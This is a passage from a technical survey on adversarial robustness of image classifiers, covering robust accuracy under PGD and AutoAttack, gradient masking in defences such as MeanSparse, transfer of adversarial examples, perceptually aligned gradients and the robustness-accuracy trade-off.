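| 0 (unaltered) | 94.1 | 87.8 | – | – |
| 1/255 | 66.5 | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 83.2 | 47.7 | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 78.8 | 17.5 | 82.1 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 61.6 | 4.0 | 63.2 |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 14.2 | 0.7 | 15.9 |
| 32/255 | – | 1.4 | – | 1.3 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network loses more than a quarter of its accuracy when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 1/255, and almost all of it at 3/255. The robust network loses less than 5 percentage points at 3/255. By linear interpolation between the measured budgets, accuracy falls to half its clean value at about 1.6/255 for the standard network and about 11/255 for the robust one, which is roughly seven times as large.

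The network adversarially trained at 8/255 loses accuracy both within and beyond that budget, with no sharp limit at 8/255. It misclassifies 12.2% of test images without an attack and 38.4% at 8/255, so the attack accounts for about 26 points of the error. Accuracy falls another 47 points between 8/255 and 16/255. The training objective covers only changes within 8/255, so an image classified correctly under attack at 8/255 can still be misclassified at 9/255.

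The two robust networks have similar accuracy at every budget, but the standard ones do not. At 3/255, the standard SVHN network still classifies 47.7% of its images correctly, compared with 3.7% for the standard CIFAR-10 network. The SVHN network is smaller and was trained for 20 epochs instead of 200, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the difference.

### How the search behaves on robust networks

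Adversarial training also makes the attacker's search more predictable. Training repeatedly lowers the loss at the points the inner attack finds, so the loss changes slowly around most images. If the loss can rise by no more than 1 within a budget of 8/255, then under a linear approximation the absolute values of the gradient entries sum to at most about 32, an average of about 0.01 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

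Small gradients alone don't make the search reliable, since gradient masking can also produce them. The gradient also has to change little from one point to the next, so that the direction computed at one step still raises the loss at the next. Training for this property directly gives some robustness. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a budget of 8/255, a network trained with a penalty on the curvature of the loss has a robust accuracy of 38.5%, and one trained to keep the loss nearly linear around each image has 52.8%. The standard network has 0%.

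On standard networks, an attack may also end in a sharp minimum of the loss. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the attacker's target class around individual adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. They judge whether an attack uses features of the data by testing whether its adversarial examples also affect retrained copies of the network. The loss had a sharp minimum around examples that had little effect on the copies, but around examples that also affected them, it curved as gently as it does around ordinary test images.

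Adversarial examples in sharp minima are easy to undo. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial images with ordinary PGD and with Nakkiran's attack, which is designed to fool one network but not retrained copies of it. They then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. The network still assigned the attacker's class to 95% of the ordinary PGD images, but it returned 86% of the images from Nakkiran's attack to their original class. Small perturbations from Nakkiran's attack succeeded much less often against adversarially trained networks.

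Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at similar losses, which fits this account. More recent evidence comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for attacks of different strength on four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, all tested on the same 1,000 images at a budget of 4/255.

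| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 1.6 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 1.6 |

AutoAttack fools the two most robust networks on about 16 more images out of 1,000 than PGD does. The difference is largest for the ResNet-101, which had a shorter training schedule than the others, although four networks are too few to establish a pattern. Attacks stronger than AutoAttack add even less. For 11 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, adding a further targeted attack gives the lowest known robust accuracy, which is only 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points below the AutoAttack figure.

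Larger drops in accuracy occur when a defence adds a component to an adversarially trained network. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. It scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.2% when the evaluators also used adversarial images made by attacking the original network. This is below the original network's 66.6%.

### The current records

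The *RobustBench* leaderboard does not rely on AutoAttack alone, because researchers may end up designing defences that pass a fixed test without being robust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore welcome outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard shows the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure.

The current record for accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, set by a network that uses an operator called MeanSparse. Its designers inserted the operator at the activation functions of the previous record holder, a network from Bartoldson and colleagues, without retraining it. When an internal feature is close to its average value, the operator replaces it with that average. This should remove small variations that an attacker could exploit, with little loss of accuracy.

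The MeanSparse operator's output is constant within a band around the average, so its gradient there is zero. On RobustBench, an adaptive attack that uses a smooth approximation of the operator lowers the MeanSparse network's accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. The apparent improvement of about 1.6 points therefore disappears, and the original network ranks first.

Two other MeanSparse networks also lost their advantage over the original networks under stronger attacks. The RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 at 8/255 shows one falling from 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack to 42.25%, below the original network's 42.66%. Another CIFAR-10 version fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below its original's 71.07%. The original networks might also lose accuracy to a better attack, but they have no operator that blocks gradients, and they have lost at most 0.01 percentage points to attacks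 stronger than AutoAttack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and standard networks, uses the AutoAttack figures and therefore still lists 75.28% as the CIFAR-10 record. It also lists MeanSparse networks as the most robust in two other settings. One has 62.12% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy, and the other has 87.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 95.51% clean accuracy. Adaptive attacks lowered the robust accuracy of the three MeanSparse networks above by 2 to 3.2 points, so these two robust accuracies are probably too high as well.

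Robust accuracy has improved a lot since the first standard version of adversarial training. On RobustBench, the current CIFAR-10 leader has a robust accuracy about 30 percentage points higher than the network of Mądry and colleagues. The leader was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, and most of the other top entries also used millions. According to Bunzel, the newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024.

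### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. For each of 186 robust networks on RobustBench, the study subtracts a standard network's clean accuracy from the robust network's. The difference depends heavily on which standard network is the reference. The table compares two choices, the best published result on the dataset and a standard network with the same architecture. All figures are averages, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

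| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Their clean accuracy | Gap to best standard result | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | −12.0 | −7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | −7.7 | −4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | −29.5 | −14.0 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | −17.9 | −8.5 (30 networks) |

The best standard results often come from much larger networks, some pretrained on very large image collections, so comparing robust networks with them overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer, but many robust networks have no standard result for their exact architecture. Bunzel substitutes a related architecture in those cases, and the table omits them. The two CIFAR-10 networks that Crawford and colleagues trained with matching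 settings differed by 6.3 points, close to the average gap of 7.9.

This comparison may understate how much clean accuracy is lost through robust training, because many of the robust networks learned from millions of synthetic images and the standard references usually did not. The list of 98 CIFAR-10 networks also includes four with a robust accuracy below 2%, which lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. The network with the largest gap in clean accuracy to the best standard result, 54.8 points, is a small one trained so that its robustness could be proved. It classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 32.2% provably withstand every change within the budget.

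Better training has raised both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy, while the current leader has 93.7% and 73.7%. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy applies when architecture and data stay the same, as in the experiments with the TRADES weight. A system that mixes a robust network with a standard one reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, but a successful attack on it may exploit the features of either network.

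Clean accuracy also affects what researchers can learn from attacks, because an image that a network misclassifies from the start provides no evidence about which change fools the network. On the current CIFAR-10 leader, attacks turn a correct classification into a wrong one for about 20% of the test images. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the share is 43%.

### Transfer between standard and robust networks

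An adversarial example built on one network often fools others, and this transfer can show whether two networks respond to similar patterns. Targeted attacks are a stronger test because two networks can misclassify an image for different reasons, but they are less likely to agree by accident on one particular wrong class out of 1,000.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested how the transfer of adversarial images depends on the robustness of the source network used to build them. Their sources were ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, adversarially trained at different ℓ2 budgets. They took 1,000 images, one from each class, and assigned each a different wrong class as its target. They ran 300 steps of a gradient attack that raises the target's logit, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. To help the images transfer, the attack randomly transforms the image before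 each gradient computation, smooths the gradient and carries over part of the previous step.

The table gives the percentage of images that other networks assigned to the chosen target class. The first four networks are convolutional, like the source network. ViT is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with text descriptions.

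| Network under attack | Standard source | Source trained at ℓ2 0.1 | Source trained at ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by less than a tenth of one step out of 255. Yet images built on the slightly robust network trained with this budget transfer better to every network in the table than images built on a standard one. Transfer to the convolutional networks peaks at about this budget and declines at larger ones, while images built on the network trained at a budget of 1 fool the two transformers in the table more often.

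The choice of loss matters much less for a robust source model. On a standard source, replacing the logit loss with cross-entropy cut the success rate on VGG16 from 40.0% to 9.6%. On the source trained at a budget of 1, cross-entropy reached 69.3% and the logit loss 62.4%.

Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the features each source uses. A strongly robust network ignores many of the non-robust features that standard networks use, so an attack on it doesn't need to change them and fails to fool a standard network that depends on them. A slightly robust network still uses many of them. The strongly robust sources did not simply resist the attack, since its limit of 16/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 24, far beyond the budget of 1 used to train the last source in the table.

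Adversarial images built on standard networks mostly fail to transfer to adversarially trained ones. When Springer and colleagues attacked networks adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, images built on a standard source did not transfer, even though the changes were larger than those the networks were trained to resist. Success rose substantially as the source became more robust. Failed transfer is weaker evidence that two networks use different features than successful transfer is that they share them. An attack on a standard network can change its prediction by altering only fine patterns, so the two networks may still share larger features that the attack did not need to alter.

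*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found the same effect on CIFAR-10, with transfer peaking when the source's training budget is about 1/16. Targeted attacks improved greatly and untargeted attacks slightly. Both studies tested a limited set of source networks, so the best training budget may differ for other architectures.

### Which wrong class an attack reaches

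Robust accuracy measures how many predictions an attack changes, but not which classes they change to. On a standard network, the new class mostly depends on the attacker's choice. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary PGD at 8/255 almost always reached the chosen class. On a robust network, the same perturbation size may be enough to reach a nearby class but not a distant one.

Results for two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 suggest that an attack is weaker when it must aim at a single wrong class. Crawford and colleagues' network withstood such attacks on 61.6% of images. A RobustBench network with nearly the same clean accuracy (87.0% compared with 87.8%) withstood AutoAttack, which tries all nine wrong classes, on only 49.3%. The networks and attacks differ in other ways too, but on Mądry and colleagues' network a single untargeted attack reduced accuracy to within a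 point of what the full AutoAttack ensemble reached. The freedom to choose the easiest wrong class therefore probably explains much of the 12-point difference.

An untargeted attack with the cross-entropy loss tends to move an image towards the wrong class with the highest logit, because that class's logit gradient has the largest weight among the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 this is often a class that looks similar to the correct one. Attacks on robust networks commonly make them classify cats as dogs and automobiles as trucks, and cat images are usually among the easiest to attack.

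An attack that changes a network's prediction from cat to dog is weak evidence about which features made the attack work, because networks also confuse cats with dogs on unaltered photographs. The attack may have altered something specific to dogs, such as the shape of the muzzle, or the image may have been so close to the decision boundary that almost any change would have moved it across. A targeted attack towards an unrelated class, such as from cat to truck, distinguishes these possibilities better, but on a robust network it often needs a perturbation budget well above 8/255.

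## Large perturbations that draw the target class

An attack often cannot make a robust network predict a very different class within the training budget, so researchers also run attacks with budgets large enough to make the changes obvious. These attacks don't measure robustness, because they may change the image's true class. Researchers use them to find which changes raise the score of a chosen class when a change can be as large as a wheel or a whole muzzle.

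### Attacks far beyond the training budget

Researchers start with a test image and choose a wrong class as the target. They use projected gradient descent (PGD) to change the image so that the network's score for the target class rises, or so that the loss computed with that class as the label falls. The limit on the perturbation's size is many times larger than the one used in adversarial training. They run the same attack on a standard network and a robust one and compare the final images.

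Tsipras and colleagues ran an untargeted version, in which PGD raised the loss on the correct class. They used CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives their budgets for the two photographic datasets, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset and norm | Training budget | Attack budget | Ratio |
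|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 (about 32/255) | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

An ℓ2 budget of 40, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each color value by about 26/255, compared with less than 1/255 for the training budget of 1.

Attacked images looked like noisy copies of the originals on the standard networks, but on the robust networks the attack added salient parts of another class. Tsipras and colleagues judged that these results could often pass for samples of that class. Blending an original image with its attacked version in varying proportions gave a smooth and plausible sequence from one class to the other. They also took the images as evidence against gradient masking, because a gradient that leads to recognisable images of other classes is probably not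 misleading the attack.

Targeted attacks give the same contrast. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran attacks on a robust Restricted ImageNet network, targeting several classes in turn, with 500 steps of length 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 300. That budget is hardly a limit, because a uniformly grey image can move by at most about 194 before every value reaches 0 or 1. The same photograph came to resemble a different class for each target.

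The noise-like perturbations found on standard networks are weaker evidence about the features a network uses than the recognizable images found on robust ones. A standard network may also respond to muzzles and wheels, but an attack can use its whole perturbation budget on noise-like changes that raise the loss steeply. Adversarial training makes the loss much less sensitive to most of these changes, so the attack has to use changes that the network must respond to in order to stay accurate.

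### Generating images with one classifier

If an attack can draw a class onto a photograph, it may also be able to draw one almost from scratch. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained under ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. For each class y, they computed the mean and covariance of its training images and drew a random starting image x₀ from the normal distribution with those values. PGD then lowered the loss for that class:

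$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)$$

The ImageNet attack used 60 steps of length 1 and a budget of 40. The network had been trained only to classify, with an accuracy of just 45%, and had no image generator attached, but its samples were varied and often realistic. The starting images are blurry but have the typical colours and layout of the class, so these parts of the final image may come from the data and not from the classifier.

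Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their samples with the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier, the Inception network, is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. Their ImageNet samples scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. But BigGAN did better on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. BigGAN scored 7.4, and their samples scored 36.0. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN also had the higher Inception Score, at 9.2 compared with 7.5.

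Santurkar and colleagues explain this disagreement by noting that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which can transfer to the Inception network and raise its confidence whether or not they look right to a person. A high score from a second classifier is therefore poor evidence that an attack has drawn a realistic object.

The same method can repair images. Santurkar and colleagues replaced a 60 by 60 patch of a photograph with the image's average colour, then raised the score of the true class while penalising changes outside the patch. The filled-in region usually resembled the original. Even when it did not, it often looked plausible, which suggests that the network fills in content typical of the class rather than of the particular photograph.

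Large perturbations can reveal that a robust network relies on unwanted features, including ones outside the object. Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained networks only to tell horses from zebras. Attacks on a network trained under an ℓ2 budget changed the animals' coats as expected. Attacks on a network trained under an ℓ∞ budget failed to turn zebras into horses, apparently because the network associated horses with blue sky. Adversarial training did not prevent this because the task was easy enough to solve from the background.

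*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Guidance from a robust classifier produced better images than guidance from a standard one.

### Recovering an image from its internal representation

Class scores depend on only part of what a network computes. A ResNet-50 reduces an image to 2,048 numbers in its second-to-last layer, its representation R(x), and calculates all the logits from them. An attack can aim at the whole representation instead of one class. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂ and searched for a change δ that gives the source the target's representation:

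$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

The experiments used two ResNet-50 networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, one standard and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The standard network classified 98.0% of unaltered images correctly and the robust one 92.4%. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 3, accuracy was 4.7% for the standard network and 81.9% for the robust one. The search for a matching representation ran for 10,000 steps with practically no limit on how much the image could change.

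For the standard network, the altered image had almost the same representation as the target but often still looked like the source. For the robust network, it looked like the target, though not in every detail. The robust network gave the same result when the search started from random noise, and when the target came from a class absent from the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the altered image could move from the source. Small changes brought the standard network's representation of the image close to that of the target. The robust network required changes much larger than those it was trained to resist, and even under tight limits some salient parts of the target appeared in the altered image. They suggest that two images may need similar content to have similar representations in a robust network. Their evidence comes from a gradient search, which can miss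 counterexamples.

Changing an image to maximise one of the 2,048 numbers shows what that number responds to. In the robust network, each number produced the same kind of pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, whatever the starting image. The test photographs with the highest values for a number also tended to contain its pattern, so the patterns are not only a product of the search. For the standard network, the results looked meaningless.

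Earlier work produced clearer pictures from standard networks by adding constraints, such as smoothing the image or restricting the search to natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to know whether a picture reflects the network or the added constraint. Their method avoids this problem, but adversarial training is itself a constraint, which they describe as a prior on the features a network can learn. The pictures are therefore good evidence of what the robust network learned, but not of what a standard network learned.

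### Perceptually aligned gradients and their measurement

A network has perceptually aligned gradients if its input gradients for a class look to people like parts of that class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, use the term when many gradient steps towards a class produce an image that resembles it, while others use it for a single gradient displayed as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that such pictures follow the object's edges on robust networks and look like noise on standard ones.

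Most studies judge by eye whether gradients are perceptually aligned. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, write that no quantitative measure existed and that one is hard to define because an image can be made to look more like a cat in countless equally good ways. So there is no single correct gradient to compare with. They ran a large targeted attack and inspected the changes.

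*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) replaces visual inspection with a comparison between the classifier's gradient and the score, the direction in pixel space in which an image becomes more probable as a natural image. A diffusion model estimates the score, and a perceptual similarity metric measures how close the gradient is to it. This makes networks comparable on one scale, but it uses the diffusion model as a substitute for human judgement. Experiments with participants are needed to determine whether people would assign an altered image to the target class.

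### Alignment without adversarial training, and with very little of it

If only adversarial training produced class-like changes, they might be a by-product of that procedure. Kaur and colleagues tested another way of making classifiers robust, randomized smoothing. It averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+n)\,]$$

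Here f is an ordinary network trained on images with added random noise, and σ is the noise strength. Averaging makes the prediction change slowly, and the prediction provably stays constant within a certain ℓ2 distance of an image.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with noise of σ = 0.5, half the full range of a pixel value. They ran targeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 40 and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. Attacks on the smoothed network and on an adversarially trained one produced images that resembled the target class, but attacks on a standard network did not. With σ = 1, the attack tended to draw a single object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the image. Images generated from random starting points often lacked overall coherence, such as a solar dish made up of several overlapping dishes.

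A classifier needs only a little robustness for large perturbations to draw the target class. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly, without an attack and under ten-step PGD.

| Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
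|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

Aggarwal and colleagues then attacked the networks at 32/255. Attacks on the standard network produced noisy images, but attacks on all the others often produced images that resembled another class: cats turned into dogs, frogs into deer and trucks into cars. This happened even with the network trained at 1/255, which classified fewer than one image in 20 correctly when attacked at the usual budget of 8/255. A network with very low robust accuracy can therefore still show class-like changes under a large attack. Two of the three examples are also changes to a similar class, which is easier to reach than an unrelated one.

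*MAGIC* (2022) uses this overlap to edit and generate images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which is trained with a small perturbation budget and keeps high clean accuracy. Such classifiers are useful for studying features because their accuracy is closer to that of standard networks.

### Training for alignment directly

Robust training produces aligned gradients, but does alignment also produce robustness? To separate the two, Ganz and colleagues trained networks on unaltered images only and added a term that rewards alignment:

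$$L_{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\;g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

For every class t, the term takes the cosine between the input gradient of that class's output and a reference direction g(x,t). The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The term constrains the gradient's direction but not its length, because shortening gradients is already known to give some robustness.

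The reference directions came from several sources. The simplest point from the image towards a representative of the target class, such as the average of all its training images or a single image chosen arbitrarily. The most elaborate use a diffusion model and Bayes' rule:

$$\nabla_x\log p(t\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid t)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

The left side is the direction that makes the image more likely to belong to class t. A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right, one with the class given and one without it.

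Ganz and colleagues tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly in their tests.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Aligned with one arbitrary image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
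| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

All the aligned networks gained robustness without training on attacked images, and large attacks on them produced changes that resembled the target class. Raising λ, the weight on the alignment term, made these changes look better and increased robust accuracy. The method worked best where adversarial training is weak. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment with a diffusion model gave 43.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% and clean accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%.

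Ganz and colleagues conclude that the link between alignment and robustness runs in both directions. Their experiments support a link but do not establish that resemblance to human perception causes the robustness. Training gradients to point towards one arbitrary photograph of a truck still gave 46.6% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 budget, although that direction is a crude stand-in for what people regard as truck-like. The alignment term may work partly because it replaces noisy gradients with smooth ones that vary little between neighbouring images. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, the network adversarially trained under that norm was clearly more robust than all the aligned ones on this architecture.

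### Why robust gradients might look like objects

In an early explanation, Tsipras and colleagues argued that the features a network keeps after adversarial training should be closer to those people use, because the training forces it to ignore small pixel changes, as people do. This explains why gradients stop looking like noise but not why they look like objects.

A more specific explanation assumes that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Moving along the manifold turns one natural image into another, for example by lengthening an ear, while moving off it adds patterns that no photograph contains, such as static. *MAGIC* mentions an earlier conjecture that adversarial training brings gradients closer to this manifold, and Srinivas and colleagues formalize it as a theorem.

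They call a network off-manifold robust if random noise that leaves the manifold changes its output much less than random noise in general. For very small noise, the change in output is the gradient multiplied by the noise, so its average square is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Restricting the noise to off-manifold directions keeps only the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. The ratio of the two average squares is therefore

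$$\frac{\|\nabla f-\nabla^{\mathrm{on}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

where ∇ᵒⁿf is the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold. This ratio is also the natural measure of how far the gradient departs from the manifold. So a network is off-manifold robust exactly when its gradients lie close to the manifold.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the input has one direction along the data manifold and one off it, and that the output changes at a rate of 3 along the first and 4 along the second. The off-manifold share of the squared gradient norm is then 16/25, or 0.64, and the gradient looks mostly like noise. If training lowers the off-manifold rate to 0.5, that share falls to 0.25/9.25, or about 0.03, and nearly all of the gradient follows natural variation.

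Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, on or off the manifold of real images. But the network must also classify real images correctly, so it cannot become insensitive to the differences between cats and dogs without losing accuracy, whereas it can become insensitive to off-manifold changes with little loss. Srinivas and colleagues tested the prediction that robust networks are therefore more robust off the manifold than on it. This held for all the networks they trained with PGD, with randomized smoothing and with a penalty on the length of the gradient, and the property correlated well with how similar the networks' input gradients were to a diffusion model's score.

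They also prove that an ideal classifier, one based on the exact process that generates images of each class, has nonzero gradients only on the parts of an image that carry information about the class. If backgrounds are independent of whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, the ideal gradient is zero on the background. But in a dataset with many different classes, the background usually carries information about the class, and an ideal classifier would use it. The robust network that linked horses with blue sky may have learned a real correlation of this kind.

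More robustness does not always improve alignment. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently. The networks that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with small perturbation budgets fit this account, since a little adversarial training may be enough to remove much of a network's sensitivity to off-manifold changes.

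The theorem also implies that alignment alone cannot guarantee robustness. The ratio does not depend on the length of the gradient. If both rates in the example were 100 times larger, the ratio would stay the same, but tiny changes to the image could flip the prediction. The theorem concerns only very small random noise around one image, so it does not rule out an adversarial example elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

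### Class-like gradients that mislead

A gradient can look meaningful for reasons unrelated to how the network classifies. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) argues this for standard classifiers. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same prediction as 7, 6 and 5. The added number can also be a function h(x) of the image. Every logit's gradient then gains the same extra term ∇h, which can have almost any pattern, while the predictions and accuracy stay the same.

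The objection applies to the gradient of a single logit. A term added equally to every logit cancels in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, because the weights on the logit gradients sum to zero. The choice of loss therefore matters when interpreting a large attack. Kaur and colleagues maximised a single logit because the images looked better than with cross-entropy, but a change that raises every logit equally can help that attack without making the target class more probable. No one deliberately adds such a term to ordinary networks, but training does not determine it. The paper that raised the objection suggests that structured gradients in standard networks may arise because the logits implicitly model how probable an image is for each class.

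A classifier can have low robustness even when attacks on it produce perturbations that resemble the target class. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes a defence that gives a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts, and combines predictions from several of its layers. Attacks on it produced perturbations that resembled the target class, and its robust accuracy looked high even without adversarial training. Later that year, a team that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr traced the high accuracy to gradient masking caused by the random elements and the way the defence combines predictions. Attacks adapted to both reduced robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 from about 62% to below 15% on CIFAR-10, and from about 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100.

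This case contradicts the inference that recognisable perturbations make gradient masking unlikely. The weaker attacks did find class-like patterns, but the adapted attacks found other changes within the same budget that fooled the network far more often. Averaging over resolutions and random shifts probably favours coarse patterns, because fine ones do not survive the resizing, and coarse patterns are more likely to resemble objects. An image produced by a large attack is therefore better evidence about a network's features if the network also resists strong attacks at small budgets.

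## Training new networks on perturbed images

Deciding what the images produced by large attacks resemble is a matter of judgment. A less subjective test is to train a new network on perturbed images and measure how well it classifies ordinary photographs. If it does well, the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the real classes, even if people cannot see them. This reasoning is easiest to follow in a small artificial task, where the effect of every pattern can be calculated.

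### One strong feature and many weak ones

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature has a mean shifted 0.03 towards the label and noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the shift at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean of the average is then three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

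An attack that shifts every weak feature by 0.06 puts their average three standard deviations on the wrong side, so a classifier that uses the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The shifted features have exactly the distribution of the other class, so no classifier can detect the attack from them.

Tsipras and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let p be the probability that the strong feature agrees with the label, and let η be the mean of the weak features. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then under an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more

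$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

The proof counts cases. In 95% of unaltered examples, the strong and weak features point to the same class. In the other 5% they conflict, and the weak features are right. A classifier that errs on only 1% of examples can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attack reverses the weak features, so 95% of the examples now contain a conflict in which the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the old ones, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which gives the right class for at most 19% of all examples. In the remaining 5% of attacked examples, both kinds of feature point to the wrong class. A classifier could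 get these right by predicting against both, but it would then lose far more clean accuracy than it gained in robustness.

By the same formula, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution of the data.

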